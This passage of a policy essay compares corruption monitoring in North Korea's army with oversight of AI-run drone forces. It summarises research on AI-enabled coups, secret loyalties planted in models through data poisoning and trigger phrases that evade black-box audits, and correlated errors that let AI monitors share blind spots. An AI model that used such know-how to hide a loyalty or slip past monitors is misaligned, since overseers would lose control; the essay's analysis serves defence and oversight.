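Olken suggests that the villagers were free-riding. A worker who doesn't get his wages loses his own money, so he has a strong reason to complain. When gravel goes missing, each villager loses only a little and can leave the complaint to somebody else. Army fuel is more like the gravel, because a soldier may know that his commander sells it, but he loses little from the theft and could lose a great deal by reporting it.

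In *Monitoring Corruption*, a working paper that builds on Olken's experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that villagers' participation did substantially reduce missing spending in villages without an audit, but the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people make less effort when they can rely on an effective auditor.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing overlapping watchers, and an auditor and villagers together did no better than the auditor alone. That could be because the audits had already stopped the thefts that villagers were best at noticing. Also, unlike security officers, villagers have no superior who might punish them for staying silent.

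### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a single auditor with several monitors who also check each other and together cost the same. In Gujarat, the engineers repeated the auditors' readings, but the auditors never repeated the engineers'. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026), from the corruption research programme GI-ACE, adds one monitor to a bribery game that otherwise has none. The monitor can pay to report a bribe offer, and the report has a 50% chance of getting the briber fined. This design can show the effect of adding a first monitor, but not whether a third would be worth paying for.

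A fair test of overlapping checks against a single auditor seems possible. Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper audits cost about $400 more per plant each year than the old ones, and that the repeat readings added $180. Researchers could choose and pay every auditor centrally, keep the repeat readings at some plants, and at others spend the same $180 on longer visits by the original auditor. At a third group of plants, two auditors could share the same total budget and each earn a bonus for proving that the other had falsified a reading.

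An experiment would need to keep the same auditors together for several years, because the models suggest that this rivalry breaks down once the rivals expect to meet again. Pairing strangers for ten rounds may show how collusion starts, but not how it is sustained.

### What carries over to the KPA

The participants in Munich earned about €14 on average, and those who rolled dice had no reason to fear being caught. Doubling the payments didn't change how much the British participants lied, but that is little evidence of how officers who risk execution would behave. A frightened officer might report an offence at once or help to hide it more carefully, and experiments with students can't show which reaction is more common.

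The students were also strangers who never had to see each other again, so the laboratory results may understate collusion among officers who live together for years. But Schikora's officials paid only a small fixed cost for helping the briber, and a real risk of death would deter some people.

Gujarat's auditors are more useful for comparison because they were professionals who lied in their ordinary work. But losing a licence is a much smaller risk than losing one's life, and nothing in the study suggests that a factory could have an auditor's family arrested. The regulator was also willing to penalise some plants, so accurate reports had consequences.

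On paper, the KPA already has part of the Gujarat reform, since a regimental commander neither chooses nor pays the political officer who watches him. But in Gujarat, outside researchers with no stake in the factories assigned the auditors by lot and controlled the money. In the KPA, Pak's bureau did part of that job, and it was selling posts. Making a political officer independent of his commander does little good if he then depends on someone equally corrupt.

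The Gujarat results probably apply best to the theft of supplies. An engineer could repeat an auditor's chimney reading a week or two later, and an outsider could similarly measure the diesel in an army company's tank. A security officer's report that a colonel spoke against Kim Jong Un at dinner is harder to check, because a second investigator can only question the same frightened guests.

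## Automated forces: what tests of AI monitors and current proposals add

Inspectors can recheck the software that runs an armed drone, just as they can recheck the diesel in a tank. Several inspectors can each take a copy, give it the same order under the same conditions, and compare what the copies do.

Suppose an army replaces a regiment with 500 drones that all run on one AI model. Someone has to check that the drones obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, such as an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, and that no insider has made the software secretly loyal to himself. The army could give this work to one auditor or to several. It could also have other AI models read every order and action and raise an alarm when something looks wrong, and it would then have to decide how many different models to use.

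### A force that cannot refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials to carry out orders. If AI systems can do these people's work, a small group no longer needs their consent. A head of state could replace them with systems openly loyal to him, or an insider could build a secret loyalty into systems that everyone else trusts. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover.

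The Kims watch their officers because soldiers might turn against the ruler. Davidson and his co-authors worry about the opposite case, a force in which nobody can turn against the ruler.

Current proposals include audits for secret loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. Using several suppliers is more like creating a rival guard force than adding another watcher, because one supplier's drones could resist another's. De Bruin found that rival forces help defeat coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. Drones, unlike soldiers, have no position to lose under a new government, so someone would have to design them to resist.

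Later work has concentrated on secret loyalties. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that people can already train such loyalties into models whose inner workings are public, and that these loyalties can evade auditors who test a model only through its answers. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sets out a classification of the threat by how narrow the trigger is and how freely the model chooses what to do. In our drones, the narrowest kind might make them ignore one general's trucks when they receive a code phrase. The broadest would let the software choose, at any moment, how to help its secret master.

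Testing is a poor way to find a narrow trigger. If the trigger is one of a billion phrases that a tester might try, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Ten auditors who each run a million tests together have only about a 1% chance. An auditor who searched the training data for strange examples might do far better, so a second auditor probably adds most by examining different evidence from the first.

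Banerjee is more optimistic. In his May 2026 post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, he argues that defenders have structural advantages, and he lists tampering with training data as one way to give a model a secret loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, covers the same method. If an attacker has to change the data or the model itself, a complete record of who changed what would help to catch him, just as an accurate fuel log helps an army catch someone stealing fuel.

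### Measuring whether AI monitors fail together

Common-cause failure, in which several monitors fail for the same reason, can cancel most of the advantage of having more than one. Outsiders cannot measure it in the KPA, but they can measure it in AI models by giving several models the same questions and checking whether they get the same ones wrong.

Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because good models agree mostly by being right. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use a measure called CAPA, which counts only the agreement beyond chance:

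CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Unrelated models score 0, and the highest possible score is 1. If our two models matched on 91% of questions, they would score 0.5. CAPA also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and his co-authors compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explained part of this correlation, since more accurate models also tend to resemble a good judge, but a weaker link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

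A KPA security officer may go easy on a man he trained with. An AI monitor can be similarly lenient towards a model it has never dealt with, because the monitor would have made the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they had no company or design in common.

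Researchers in 2026 have expressed this correlation as a number of independent votes. If n monitors have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, all released by the end of 2025. On 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, the correlation r was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the panel on this dataset and clearly better on two others, scoring 84% against the panel's 78% on one of them. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

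This result supports a single auditor less than it seems to, because Kohli needed the correct answers to know which model was best. A ruler who has to choose his auditor in advance may choose badly. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question, so people share blind spots too, though apparently fewer than these models do.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by having each pick the better of two answers. The table gives the results for 400 pairs.

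| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Eleven models, large and small | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from rival companies counted for less than one and a half independent votes, and their majority vote beat the average member by only about one percentage point. On a second dataset, about the safety of AI answers, their majority vote did worse than the average member (68% against 71%), and the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. Adding weak monitors that make different mistakes can therefore help, but on the first dataset the three strong models did better without them.

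Studies of quite different subjects have found similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote sometimes overruled a model that had the right answer. An army might do better to call in a human auditor when its monitors disagree, as in the earlier model, where any one report brings in the auditor.

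Redundancy did much better in Ron, Baudry and Monperrus's *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). AI agents wrote 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that voted failed 131 times. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed less than once. Voting therefore prevented about two-thirds of the failures, and shared mistakes accounted for nearly all the rest.

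More monitors can also mean more false alarms, and tuning each one carefully doesn't remove the problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models as monitors of misbehaviour, found that models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). When asked to cite evidence, the monitors caught more violations of safety rules and permissions, but they also wrongly flagged well-behaved systems far more often.

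All of these studies measure unintentional mistakes, mostly on written questions. None of the panels had to find a planted loyalty. Two companies that train on the same public text will share many errors, but an insider at one has no easy way to put his own trigger into the other's model. He would have to poison data that both companies use. An army worried about treason should therefore have a stronger reason to buy monitors from several companies than one worried only about mistakes.

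### Officers and software compared

The security officers of two regiments have different friends and different weaknesses, so a commander who bribes one gains nothing with the other. Copies of one AI monitor share every flaw, so anyone who finds an order that slips past one copy can use it on all 500 drones. Training the monitor again from a different random starting point would help only a little. Hossain and his co-authors retrained one model this way and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between the two versions, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

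Software also has no family to threaten and can't be bribed with smuggled cigarettes. This removes the causes of many of the KPA's known failures, such as the case of a political officer who joined his commander in smuggling gold. But a commander can still bribe the people who maintain the monitor. A division has many watchers, each with influence over one unit, while a dozen engineers might control the monitor for an entire army. One corrupt engineer could do more harm than any security officer, and his position would resemble Pak Hui Chol's.

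An AI monitor could keep much better records than a security officer, because it can store everything it received and every decision it made. When an officer keeps quiet about missing fuel, nobody can tell later whether he saw it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes European Union rules that require providers of civilian "high-risk" AI to build in automatic logging and keep the logs for at least six months. However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a drone on a battlefield may be out of contact and may act faster than any commander can intervene. An auditor would then learn of a massacre only afterwards, and only if the drone and its log survived.

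Software is also easier to test. Rahman's method for keeping a watcher honest requires someone to hide real barrels of fuel, and the watcher remembers each test. An auditor can give a copy of the drone software thousands of staged unlawful orders overnight, and the drones in service will keep no record of them. This works only if the software can't distinguish a test from a real order, just as Rahman's method fails when the commander warns the watcher.

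Several auditors can examine separate copies of the drones' software at the same time without ever meeting. This makes it harder for them to collude than it is for the political and security officers in a regiment, who eat together. The auditors would need proof that the drones run the version they tested, which a digital fingerprint of the software can provide.

| KPA mechanism | Counterpart in an automated force |
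|---|---|
| Different bodies appoint the commander's watchers | Different bodies choose the auditors and the monitor models |
| Watchers report separately | Each body receives its own logs and alarms, which the commander can't edit |
| The MSC keeps agents inside the GPB | Auditors plant faults to see whether monitors and other auditors find them |
| The political officer co-signs orders | A second person or system must approve a strike |
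| The army moves officers to new posts | The army replaces one monitor with a different model |
| Promotions and privileges reward loyalty | None for software; rewards still work on its makers and auditors |
| The regime punishes relatives | None |

The requirement in the first row of the table is easy to meet on paper but harder to meet in practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an engineering standard under which an independent reviewer must be separate from the developer in technology, management and money. An auditor who uses the developer's own model for his checks fails the technology requirement, even if a different ministry pays him. The paper also argues that independence should be measured for each pair of systems rather than inferred from an organisation chart, but no outsider can do that for the GPB and the MSC.

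A second program can catch many faults in the first, but people still have to decide what the rules should be, take responsibility for the result, and stop the system when every check inside it may be compromised.

### Where the reports go

The KPA is a doubtful model for a democracy because its channels protect one man. They all report to the supreme leader, and monitors who answer to the same person do not check that person, however many there are. If a president appoints three honest and skilled auditors, they may well discover that a general has planted a secret loyalty in the army's drones. But if the drones are ready to surround parliament on the president's orders, the same auditors may report that everything works as intended.

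Automation makes this objection stronger. Even Kim needs thousands of officers to carry out his orders, and some of them might hesitate. A ruler with an obedient automated force would need only the few people who run it.

The channels could lead to different institutions instead. The legislature could appoint one auditor to look for hidden loyalties and report to an all-party committee. A court could hold the logs and rule on whether an order was lawful, while an inspector general took complaints from engineers and operators. A president who wanted to misuse the drones would have to win over or get around three bodies whose members don't owe him their jobs.

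In practice some of them may owe him that. Presidents often choose judges, and a president's party may control the legislature. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Three institutions may also wait for each other to act, as in the volunteer's dilemma, so each needs a duty that nobody else will perform. Each institution that holds a copy of the software also gives foreign spies another place to steal it.

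The reply still seems right to me in principle, provided at least one of these bodies can ground the drones without the president's consent. An auditor who can only write reports would be like Gujarat's extra inspectors, who found more violations, but the regulator hardly increased the costly penalties.

A supplier can also act as a check, as Anthropic tried to in 2026. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) recounts how the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of the company's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, among other things, and by March it was suing the department for designating it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude likens the model's right to refuse to a soldier's right not to fire on peaceful protesters. But it covers only the general-access models, so it had no part in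 the dispute.

Anthropic was able to refuse because it didn't answer to the president. But it didn't answer to voters either, and a government can look for a supplier that objects less. *When the guardrails come off*, an opinion piece from the Toda Peace Institute, calls the boundary between civilian and military AI contractual and political, and adds that "Contracts can change overnight." A limit the legislature had written into law would be harder to remove.

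### What the rules require in late 2026

International humanitarian law requires a legal review of each new weapon before use, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The state that wants the weapon carries out the review, and the rule sets no number of reviewers. States have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. This requirement keeps a person in the chain of command but creates no channel that bypasses the commander. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that existing treaties and norms do not distinguish modern AI weapons from older autonomous ones.

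Rules for AI developers require more disclosure than auditing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and say whether outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require them to hire any. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. This protection may matter more than it seems, because it was an investor with a grievance who exposed Major General Ryu when the official channels had not.

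The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by calling for developers who sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions. It does not specify how many evaluators. The EU's logging duties will not help with weapons, because the AI Act exempts purely military systems. Even for civilian systems, the duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

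Some outside reviews take place even though no law requires them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an independent assessment of Anthropic that the evaluation group METR published in November 2026. A single reviewer carried out the assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not hidden loyalties.

The Pentagon makes the clearest demand for several reviewers. The 2023 version of its directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before development begins and again before the weapons enter service. All of these officials serve under the secretary of defense, whose deputy can waive the review when the military need is urgent.
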